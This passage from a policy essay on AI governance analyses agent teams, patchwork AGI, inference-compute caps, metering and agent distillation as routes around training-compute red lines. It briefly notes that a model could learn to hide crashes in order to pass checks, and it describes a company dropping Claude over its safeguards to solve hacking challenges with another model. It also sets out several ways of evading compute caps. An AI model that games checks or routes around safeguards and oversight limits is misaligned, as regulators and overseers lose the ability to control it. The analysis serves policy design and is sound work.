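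A team of agents called Cogentic proved the prediction for five, using an internal version of Gemini 4. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how it works. A scheduler divides the problem into several directions, which separate provers explore in parallel. One group of reviewers checks each draft, and another compares drafts from the same round for shared blind spots. Reviewers treat every step as wrong until they have strict proof of it. If a draft fails but contains a correct intermediate result, the system verifies that result again and adds it to a permanent ledger. It also records dead ends. The scheduler may not guess at answers or favour a line of attack.

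The design addresses several of the problems above. The second group of reviewers is meant to catch correlated errors, and the ledger lets the work continue well beyond a single context window. Google DeepMind says Lean has also verified the main theorems, but the company had not released the Lean code as of early December, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

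Radar Digital notes that Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, guided the system. Cogentic first brought the best known bound down almost to the predicted size, then proved that the average is finite. The researchers pushed it towards the exact value, which it reached after another major step. 新智元 reports that Pagano only then understood the proof well enough to extract its central idea and extend it to other primes. He gave the general method back to the agents, which used it to prove the results in a second paper and find a new proof of the 1971 theorem.

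The proof for five therefore seems to be mostly the system's work, but Pagano's contribution was essential to what followed. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic had written six other papers a week earlier, with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt.

Dividing the credit between the team and the model is harder, because nobody has published an attempt by the same version of Gemini 4 working alone. Google DeepMind's earlier agent Aletheia also generated, checked and revised proofs. Liu recounts that in February 2026 it solved four open problems in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using an older Gemini model. The December theorem is a much greater achievement, which suggests that the stronger model mattered a great deal, but Cogentic is also a more elaborate system than Aletheia. The model probably deserves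 most of the credit for the ideas, and the team for finding the good ones and building on them over a very long proof.

Two further experiments could test this. One would give a single copy of Gemini 4 as much inference as the whole team used, and the other would run Cogentic with an older model. The second matters more for rules on training because it would show what the same team design can do with existing weights. For now, the FrontierMath scores are the better guide to that, although they don't separate the effect of the team's design from that of the extra inference.

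### Patchwork AGI and the ceiling set by the base model

Teams can also combine different models, and their agents can belong to different organisations. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. The paper calls this patchwork AGI.

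The argument starts from the uneven skills of current agents. A scaffold built for one field often makes an agent better there and worse elsewhere, and businesses have reason to buy a cheap specialist if it is good enough. This produces many agents with complementary skills, which can use standard communication protocols to find each other and pass on tasks they can't do. If the network covers enough skills, it could do everything that AGI requires, even though no single agent could. Groups of digital agents also have some advantages over human organisations, such as very fast communication and the ability to run many copies that share the same aims.

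Their small example is a team of agents that produces a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinator writes the summary. In their view, the team has an ability that none of its members has. That is true of the agents as described, but they may differ in little more than their tools. One agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the same report. The example would be stronger if the members had knowledge or skills that would be hard to combine in one agent.

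They also make the more worrying point that the change from a loose network to patchwork AGI could be gradual, but could also happen suddenly, without new training, if someone introduced a better coordinator. The agents might also set the goals and hire people for narrow or physical tasks, which would make gaps in the agents' own abilities less of an obstacle.

One objection is that the base model limits what a team of its copies can do. Carlini found that Opus 4.6 could not get past certain problems even with many more sessions. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, more capable models did better however the researchers organised them.

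This reply is right about individual steps but not about whole projects. A team cannot complete a project that requires an insight its members will never have, but it can complete one made up of many steps within their reach, even if a single copy would almost certainly fail at one of them. The limit on what a team can do therefore depends on the hardest step that nobody can break down and on how reliably the team can check its work. Nobody knows where that limit lies for most dangerous projects. The combinatorics problem that Liu describes shows that it can be well above what a model achieves alone.

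A team of different models is more complicated still, because it has no single base model. The best member for each step, including any human specialists the team can hire, limits what it can do.

### What a red line for single models would miss

Suppose a rule bans any model that can carry out some dangerous project, and a tester checks compliance by giving one copy a single session. That test could miss an ability that appears only over many sessions. In the compiler project, where an average session cost about $10, a tester who watched one session would have seen an agent fix a bug or add a feature. The tester would have had little reason to predict that thousands of sessions would produce a compiler that could build Linux.

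Such a test would also miss speed. If a lone agent needs seven months for an attack, defenders might discover it and respond, but they would have much less chance against a team that takes two weeks.

One remedy is to define the red line for a system with stated resources. The rule could ban any system that completes the project within a set number of copies, amount of inference and length of time. This would cover teams and make clear what testers have to try. But large tests are expensive, and, as with any scaffold, testers can try only the forms of organisation they think of. The MIRI draft has part of this remedy, since its definition of AI is broad enough to include a team, but it provides for testing only newly trained models.

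Patchwork AGI is harder to regulate, because the agents might belong to hundreds of companies, each running a permitted model and breaking no rule. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody can predict this kind of collective capability by examining a model, and they call for more tests of agents working together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A regulator would need to see traffic between many owners' systems to do this, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that centralised oversight may not be possible.

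## Proposals to cap inference compute

Searching for a better scaffold, retrying a failed task and running a team of agents all use tokens, which take chips to produce. The MIRI draft does not limit inference compute, but such a limit might restrict all three, even for models that people may lawfully keep.

If each attempt uses c tokens and the cap is B tokens, a scaffold can make at most B/c attempts, which becomes the k in the pass@k formula. For a task with a 0.1% success rate per attempt and attempts of a million tokens each, a cap of 20 million tokens limits the overall chance of success to about 2%, while a cap of a billion raises the limit to 63%.

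The cap becomes less effective whenever someone improves the scaffold so that attempts succeed more often or use less compute. It also has no effect on a scaffold that solves tasks in ordinary code, like the ALFWorld scaffold that never called the model.

### Limits per task, user, second and cluster

| Cap | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | Total tokens spent on one piece of work | Someone has to decide where a task begins and ends |
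| Per user | Tokens per account in a day or month | One person can open several accounts |
| Per second | How many agents can work at once, and how fast | A patient user gets the same total later |
| Per cluster | Everything that one group of connected chips can do | Several small clusters can share a job |

AI companies already limit use per customer, mostly to share out capacity and prevent abuse. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the controls that four large providers offer. Anthropic's first tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million input tokens a day. Its fourth tier allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or about 14 billion a day. Regulators could use the same systems, but they would probably have to set much lower limits.

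### Aguirre's two limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has proposed capping the rate of inference as well as total compute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI and superintelligence and encourage controllable AI tools instead. The chapter *How to not build AGI* would limit the total compute that goes into any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the rate of computing to 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would report systems above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s.

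An appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, explains what to count. The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of earlier computations that could have changed it, including training, data preparation and inference. If an input came from an AI, the computations behind that input count too. The rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

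Under these definitions, the 10^25 FLOP that the hypothetical laboratory uses for scaffold search count towards every later output, as do the 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model. The total is 1.5% of the limit, so the laboratory would have to report its work but could continue.

The laboratory might also be able to reset the count. Aguirre stops tracing an input backwards where a human has made a significant change to it, and does not count trial models that people train and then reject. The laboratory could have an engineer rewrite part of the scaffold at the end, then argue that the search no longer counts. A regulator would need a rule for how much human editing is enough to reset the count.

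Aguirre wants these caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that compute is a rough proxy for capability and that a cap would probably have to be quite low to prevent a seriously disruptive AGI. He therefore also proposes strict liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

### How much training inference can replace

The case for limiting inference as well as training owes much to Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

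effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It could stay below a legal threshold on training compute while matching models far above it.

Someone with only a few important tasks can use such multipliers. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ignoring constant factors, training takes N × D compute, and answering d questions with I tokens each takes N × d × I. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are D = 10^13 and I = 1,000, so inference compute exceeds training compute only after ten billion questions. A user with a single question could use trillions of tokens on it before inference compute became comparable to training compute.

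Ord sees a difficulty in adding inference compute to the existing thresholds, which are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If a threshold included inference, the same model could fall below it for one customer and above it for another, so the threshold would regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself.

The revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) concludes that inference complicates training thresholds, a more moderate view than the original's warning that it could break the whole approach. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and current methods often reach a point beyond which more compute doesn't help. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget.

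In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla checked the argument against public benchmark results. In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens used, but by less and less, and then levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

The underlying data do not support a trade of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

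Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute needed, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. Under the standard scaling that Ord describes, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so using 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.6 times as many FLOP. Real models often depart from that scaling, so this correction is rough, but it means that substituting inference for training takes less compute than the post suggests.

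Even the uncorrected figure of 1.4 is close to the value implied by Ord's rule, 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The main disagreement is over how far the trade continues. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) proposed a similar rate and noted that people can usefully add six orders of magnitude of inference compute on tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does little harm. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

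Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus are evidence of a limit, but they come from averaging the ten best results at each level of token use. Different models appear at different levels, so a flat curve doesn't show that any one model stopped improving. The number of tokens used to reach the best score has also tended to grow over time. Comparing two related models gives clearer evidence. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as gpt-oss-20b, although the smaller model gained more on some other tests.

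### Longer returns on agent tasks

The four benchmarks behind those plateaus consist mostly of questions with short answers. An agent with tools can learn from each result, so it may have more use for extra tokens. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the security company Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher budget, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

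In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks. They let models submit answers repeatedly and shortened the history when it became too long. In the table, a model is "still improving" if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out.

| Test | Increase from usual budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the end |
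|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| AISI hacking puzzles | Tested up to 50 million | Not given | All 10 |
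| AISI simulated network attack | Tested up to 100 million | Not given | 3 of 5 |

Plateaus depend on the task and on feedback. On the hacking tests, the software signaled when the model had succeeded, as a working exploit would. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9 points when it did not.

A cap on tokens per task would mainly affect long projects. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than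 30 million tokens.

This is good evidence that a cap would reduce what agents can do, but the cap would have to be very strict. Anthropic's first tier already lets a customer send almost 50 million tokens a day. Without a cap on training, a fixed inference cap would also soon be out of date, because new models can do more with the same number of tokens. AISI found that, with the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the simulated network attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6.

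### What 16 chips can run

The MIRI draft requires registration only above 16 H100s, so a cluster of exactly that size shows how much inference an owner could run without registering. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, that the software achieves 20% of this, and that the model has 30 billion active parameters. At two FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP. The cluster can process

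(16 × 10^15 × 0.2) / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 53,000 tokens per second.

If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 1,000 agents. In a day, the cluster could process 4.6 billion tokens, enough for about 90 attempts at AISI's 50-million-token budget. (The earlier estimate of 50 trillion tokens a year from such a cluster assumed a much smaller model and full utilisation. These assumptions give 1.7 trillion.)

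The calculation includes the tokens agents read as well as those they write, and it works best for short contexts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that the computation per token is proportional to model size when the context is short. With long contexts, each token takes more computation and memory becomes a serious limit.

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster of 16 has 1,280. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token but must keep all of them in memory. If the model has 400 billion parameters and stores each in one byte, 880 gigabytes are left. The chips also have to store intermediate results for every token in an agent's context. If these take 100 kilobytes per token, a figure that varies widely between models, the cluster has room for 8.8 million tokens of context. That is enough for 1,000 agents with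 8,800 tokens each, but only 88 agents with 100,000 each.

Memory also limits speed, because the chips must reread the model and stored results each time the agents produce another token. At a little over 3 terabytes per second per chip, reading everything takes about 24 milliseconds, so each agent can produce about 40 tokens a second. The 88 agents with long contexts would together produce fewer than 4,000 tokens a second, far below the headline figure of 53,000.

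Operators can partly avoid these limits by storing an agent's results in ordinary memory while it waits for a tool, or by letting agents with identical instructions share the memory that holds those instructions. A reasonable range for this model is therefore about 90 agents on long projects to 1,000 on short ones. The compiler project used 16 agents, though with a stronger model.

Aguirre's rate cap is 6,250 times the peak speed of the 16 chips, which by the same arithmetic is enough for more than 6 million agents under the short-context assumptions. A cap that high might restrain an enormous automated research effort, but most of the scaffolded systems described so far would fall far below it.

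### Ways around a cap

A company could call each agent in a team a separate task, or restart the compute count whenever the scaffold opens a new session. Aguirre's causal graph gives the right total in principle, since it adds up everything that contributed to the final result. Applying it would require tracing files and messages across thousands of sessions, and the compiler project alone had nearly 2,000.

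Users can also split a job between accounts or providers. This works well for independent attempts, but McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts were a poorer substitute for one long attempt when the agent had to work in a persistent environment. A user could recover some of the loss by copying notes and files between accounts. Providers can check identities and look for related accounts, but no provider sees the whole job if the user spreads it across several companies.

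Saved results are harder to handle because a cap per second or per day does not stop an agent from accumulating knowledge slowly. A scaffold, a list of failed approaches or a collection of proved lemmas may take billions of tokens to produce and almost none to reuse. People can also train another model on these records, which would move the gain into that model's weights. Unless the compute count for a task includes the compute that produced any saved files it uses, the second user of those files appears to have used very little.

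Falling prices weaken any limit that relies on cost. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Much of the decline comes from newer models, so a ban on training would probably slow it. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI also expects demand for long agent sessions to push up the price of the best models.

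A cap in FLOP is less affected by prices, but it still loosens as software and chips get more out of each operation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If that continued, the same FLOP limit would allow about 1.8 times as much agent work each year as the year before. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps to compensate.

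The hardest problem may be legitimate heavy use. Mathematicians, software companies and security teams all have good reasons to run agents for billions of tokens. A tight cap could favour attackers, because a defender has to search a whole program for flaws while an attacker needs to find only one. Regulators could license exceptions, but they would have to judge what each user was doing, which a cap on compute was supposed to avoid.

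### What metering can verify

In a registered data centre, inspectors could verify total inference fairly well. The number of chips and their maximum speed give an upper limit on the computation, and power records can show whether the chips were busy. Providers also keep detailed usage records. Ansari found that all four providers in the survey report input and output tokens for each request. Ansari also rated 20 possible controls on inference and found that 15 already have technology in commercial use.

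Those ratings assume that the operator cooperates. If the company under inspection writes the logs, it can leave out its own agents. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove which program it ran, would provide stronger evidence. The components exist, but none of the four providers offers them for ordinary model requests. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away, and that mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an output are five to ten years away. Location records are similarly incomplete, because they show where a provider accepted and routed a request but not which chip handled it.

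Aguirre proposes metering computation in the chips themselves. A licence would allow a certain amount of computation, after which the chip would need new permission from a remote authority. Chips could also be restricted to connecting with others in an approved group, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre believes relevant chips already have the features for a first version, but a robust system would need changes to later generations.

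Even a perfect meter would show how much computing took place but little about its purpose. A billion tokens could come from one long attack or a million customer questions. To enforce a cap per task, inspectors would need records linking requests to each other, and probably some of the requests' content, which would intrude on users' privacy much more than metering would.

A lighter option is to make companies declare their limits in advance. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that they state the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. But a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls, so the declaration would need to cover whole sessions as well.

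Most of this evidence is unavailable outside registered facilities. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own 16 H100s has no provider to count tokens, check identities or cut off access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open models only about four months behind closed ones on its capability index. Lowering the registration threshold would cover more of these clusters, but also many more ordinary businesses and universities. On-chip metering would help only as new chips replaced older ones, or if owners installed updates that restricted their own hardware.

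Governments pose a further problem for a treaty. Ansari found no control on inference that would be adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Inspectors from another country could still count the chips at a declared site, but would have to find undeclared sites by other means.

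## Training a model on the records of scaffolded agents

The gains from a scaffold normally last only while the scaffold is running. A developer can make some of them permanent by training a model on records of the scaffolded system's work. The model can then do by itself part of what used to take tools, repeated attempts or a team of agents. Researchers call this agent distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any lasting transfer of task-solving knowledge from one agent to another. The knowledge can be stored in weights, reusable files or the scaffold's code. Only a transfer into weights requires a training run, which is often tiny.

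### From trajectories to weights

Luo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make a program work with a new version of a library. The agent replaces a removed function with its apparent successor everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, and undoes the change. It then writes a small wrapper that preserves the old behaviour, and all the tests pass. Much of the trajectory is useless for other tasks, but the habit of trying a local fix and running the full tests is worth copying.

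A developer can teach a model such habits by repeating four steps:

1. Run the scaffolded system on many tasks and save every trajectory.
2. Check the results and discard the trajectories that failed.
3. Fine-tune a model on the rest, so that it learns to predict the agent's next action from the record so far.
4. Put the improved model back in the scaffold and start again, with harder tasks if possible.

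In the earlier example, a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, or 88% of the time with twenty attempts and a perfect checker. The developer then trains the model only on the successful attempts. If training raises the model's own rate to 50%, one attempt now achieves much of the success rate that used to require twenty. Twenty attempts by the new model may then solve harder tasks that the original model almost always failed in the first round.

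The idea is older than language-model agents. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues described it as expert iteration, in which a neural network (the apprentice) learns from a slow search (the expert). AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, similarly searched many moves ahead, trained its network to predict the moves the search selected, and searched again with the improved network. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that one copy could not, and a new assistant then learns to imitate the group. Christiano hoped this would keep AI systems close to human judgement as they became more capable.

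Toby Ord worries that developers could use the same loop to get around limits on training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's summary of the argument, a model would use large amounts of inference to produce high-quality data, and developers would train a better model of about the same size on it. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this are in place, with inference prices falling quickly and developers choosing smaller models that are cheap to run. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The public data do not show whether any company is running the loop.

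### Results on software repair

Software repair suits this method because tests can check the results. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) did without tests. They gave a strong "teacher" model a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix some type of problem near it. The teacher made a change and wrote a request describing it. It then tried to reproduce the change from the request alone, and a program selected trajectories by how many lines the two versions shared.

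This produced more than 200,000 trajectories. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such data scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, or 54.2% with a longer context window. Shen and colleagues estimate that beating earlier fully open agents costs about $2,000, including data and training.

Smaller collections can also work. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model on another model's successful trajectories from a set of about 2,400 tasks. The fine-tuned model scored 43.0% on the same benchmark. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, at 9.0% without such training. SWE-Master-32B, built from that model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), scored 61.4%. These two 32B models ran in different scaffolds, so training may not explain the whole difference.

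Models trained this way still benefit from a scaffold that gives them more inference:

| Model | Score after training | Score with extra inference |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-TRACE-4B | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| DeepSWE-32B | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| SWE-Master-32B | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| SWE-TRACE-30B | 63.5% | 71.2% |

These are the gains that a second round of training would try to absorb.

Developers have also distilled teams of agents into single models. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes how the developers of Chain-of-Agents collected trajectories from a team of specialised agents, removed the trivial and incorrect ones, and used the remaining 16,433 to train a single model. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that single models trained on records of agents debating each other reasoned and corrected themselves well, while using only as much compute as one agent. If this holds for harder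 work, an ability that first appears in a team could later appear in a single agent.

### Alternating between training and scaffold search

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated between improving a model's weights and improving its scaffold. In the training phase, a small model made eight attempts at each problem and learned from the correct ones. In the search phase, the weights stayed fixed while Meta-Harness, the search program described earlier, looked for a better scaffold. The next training phase used that scaffold. The models had 2 billion parameters for factual questions and mathematics, and 4 billion for chess puzzles.

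| Test | Scaffold search only | Training only | All training, then all search | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, with a search tool | 38.3% | 38.3% | 43.0% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 24.8% |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8% | 22.2% | Not given | 29.8% |

On the factual questions, the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61% with scaffold search alone, but only modestly with training alone. Training was better than scaffold search at getting the model to extract the answer once it had the document.

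On mathematics problems, 96% of the model's responses initially hit the token limit before they finished, and no scaffold could fix this. A scaffold search of 46,080 attempts with the original weights raised the share of responses with a readable final answer by 0.6 percentage points. After a short round of training, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised it by 3.5 points. An experiment that holds the weights fixed can therefore underestimate what scaffold search would achieve after a little training.

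Long training phases worked less well because the model adapts to one scaffold and then does worse in the next. The best fixed schedule used phases a third as long as those in the table and reached 50.1% on factual questions and 28.3% in mathematics.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Kim, Lee and colleagues used the test set to pick each method's best point. The mathematics test also had only 60 problems. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, so the small models had help from a much stronger one, and the attempt counts don't include the compute it used. The advantage of alternating is still large and appears in all three areas. Nobody has shown the same effect in a frontier model.

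### Limits of the loop

A task that the system never solves produces no successful trajectories to train on. If the system succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a developer needs about a thousand attempts for each successful example. Training on easier tasks first may help the model work up to the hard one, but only if tasks of intermediate difficulty exist.

Failed attempts can still be useful for training. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a second model judge every step of the failed trajectories. They trained on the correct steps and kept the wrong ones as context, so that the model would learn to recover from mistakes without copying them. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when they discarded the failed trajectories.

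Training can also reinforce errors. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6's average score across five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205 after training on unfiltered trajectories, but rose to 0.421 after training on filtered ones. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that stricter checking made little difference. One likely reason is that their student model learned from a stronger teacher, whose flawed attempts still showed it how to navigate a large program. The *daVinci-Agency* experiment used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output and so has less to gain from a bad example.

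A solution can pass a check and still be wrong. For example, a model trained on the simple agents' patches from the AI Cyber Challenge study could learn to hide crashes rather than fix their causes.

The student may also be too small. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which models cannot learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. The two SWE-TRACE models fit this pattern, with the 4-billion-parameter version performing well below the 30-billion one. Some abilities stay outside the weights whatever the model's size, so a model trained on records of an agent running code still needs a computer to run code on.

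Shen and colleagues add that a student rarely does much better than its teacher. They expect reinforcement learning may be necessary at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. In the four-step loop, however, the teacher is the whole scaffolded system, which can be much more capable than the model inside it.

### How little training compute it takes

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a billion tokens of trajectories, the total is

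6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about one-fiftieth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft, and the training would take about three hours on 16 H100s. If a trajectory has 32,000 tokens, a billion tokens is about 31,000 trajectories. Training once on 200,000 trajectories of that length would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, still only about an eighth of the threshold.

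Producing the data can take far more. Inference needs only a third as much compute per active parameter per token, but the developer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the teacher has P_T active parameters, the student has P_S, and the developer keeps a fraction f of the tokens, then

inference compute / training compute = P_T / (3 × f × P_S).

If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and half the tokens are kept, generating the data takes about twice as much compute as training on it. On hard tasks, where perhaps 1% of the tokens are kept, it takes about a hundred times as much. In the example above, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to cross the monitoring threshold. *ProST* (2025) calls collecting multi-agent trajectories directly from frontier models "prohibitively expensive" and instead uses a model to rewrite 2,708 single-agent trajectories as teamwork.

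The draft would not count this inference as training, though the rule is less clear for methods like WHALE, which generate attempts and update weights within one program. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by generating all the data before updating any weights.

The hypothetical laboratory from the discussion of the draft shows how large the gap is. Its 10^25 FLOP search would generate about 10^15 tokens. It could train gpt-oss-120b on the best 0.03% of them, about 330 billion tokens, and stay just below the monitoring threshold.

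### The dispute over copying Claude

A developer can also collect trajectories from someone else's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

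In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figure for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July and named seven companies in all. It attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same period and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

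One case in the September report closely resembles the loop. Anthropic says Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and used another American company's leading model to solve them. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because of its safeguards.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the matter. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical evidence such as network addresses and account data. In September, American agencies including the National Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry owes to distillation. Chen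 and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies Anthropic later named. He called the June accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the method itself is legitimate but objects to its covert, unauthorised use.

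The number of exchanges shows that large-scale collection is possible, but it doesn't measure how much capability the collection transferred. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the second claim is true, it matters a great deal for red lines, because filtering dangerous topics out of the data would not be enough. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim.

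A training threshold would catch only the largest of these campaigns. If each exchange averages 1,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 151 million exchanges would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's threshold for monitoring but below its threshold for banning further training. Training the same model on the 16 million exchanges reported in February would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

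### Counting the compute behind the data

A regulator could add the inference compute that produced the data to the training total. The hypothetical laboratory's total would then rise from just under 10^22 FLOP to over 10^25, far above the level at which the draft's ban applies. The rule would therefore be effective in the most worrying case, in which a developer uses enormous amounts of inference to find rare successes and then trains on them.

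It would do little about cheap distillation. If Shen and colleagues used H100s for their $2,000 project, the 40 days of processor time they report could supply at most about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP for data and training together, which is still below the monitoring threshold. They also published their trajectories, so others can train on them without generating any data. A buyer of transcripts from a closed model may not know the model's size or how many failed attempts the seller threw away.

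Failed attempts are the main difficulty. Inspectors could easily check a count of only the trajectories that enter the training set by looking at the data, but in the example with a 1% survival rate, that count would leave out 99% of the inference. Counting the failures too would mean either trusting the developer's records of trajectories that may no longer exist or metering all of the developer's inference.

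A broad rule would also catch a lot of harmless training. A company's customer-service agents might process 10^15 tokens a year on a model with 30 billion active parameters. If the company fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of the best conversations, the rule might attribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the small model, although nearly all of that inference served customers. Web pages increasingly contain AI-written text, so the rule could also attribute compute that nobody can trace to a developer who trained on them. Aguirre's accounting would also count the compute used to train the model that wrote the data. By that measure, a small spam filter trained on labels from a frontier model could exceed the draft's limits.

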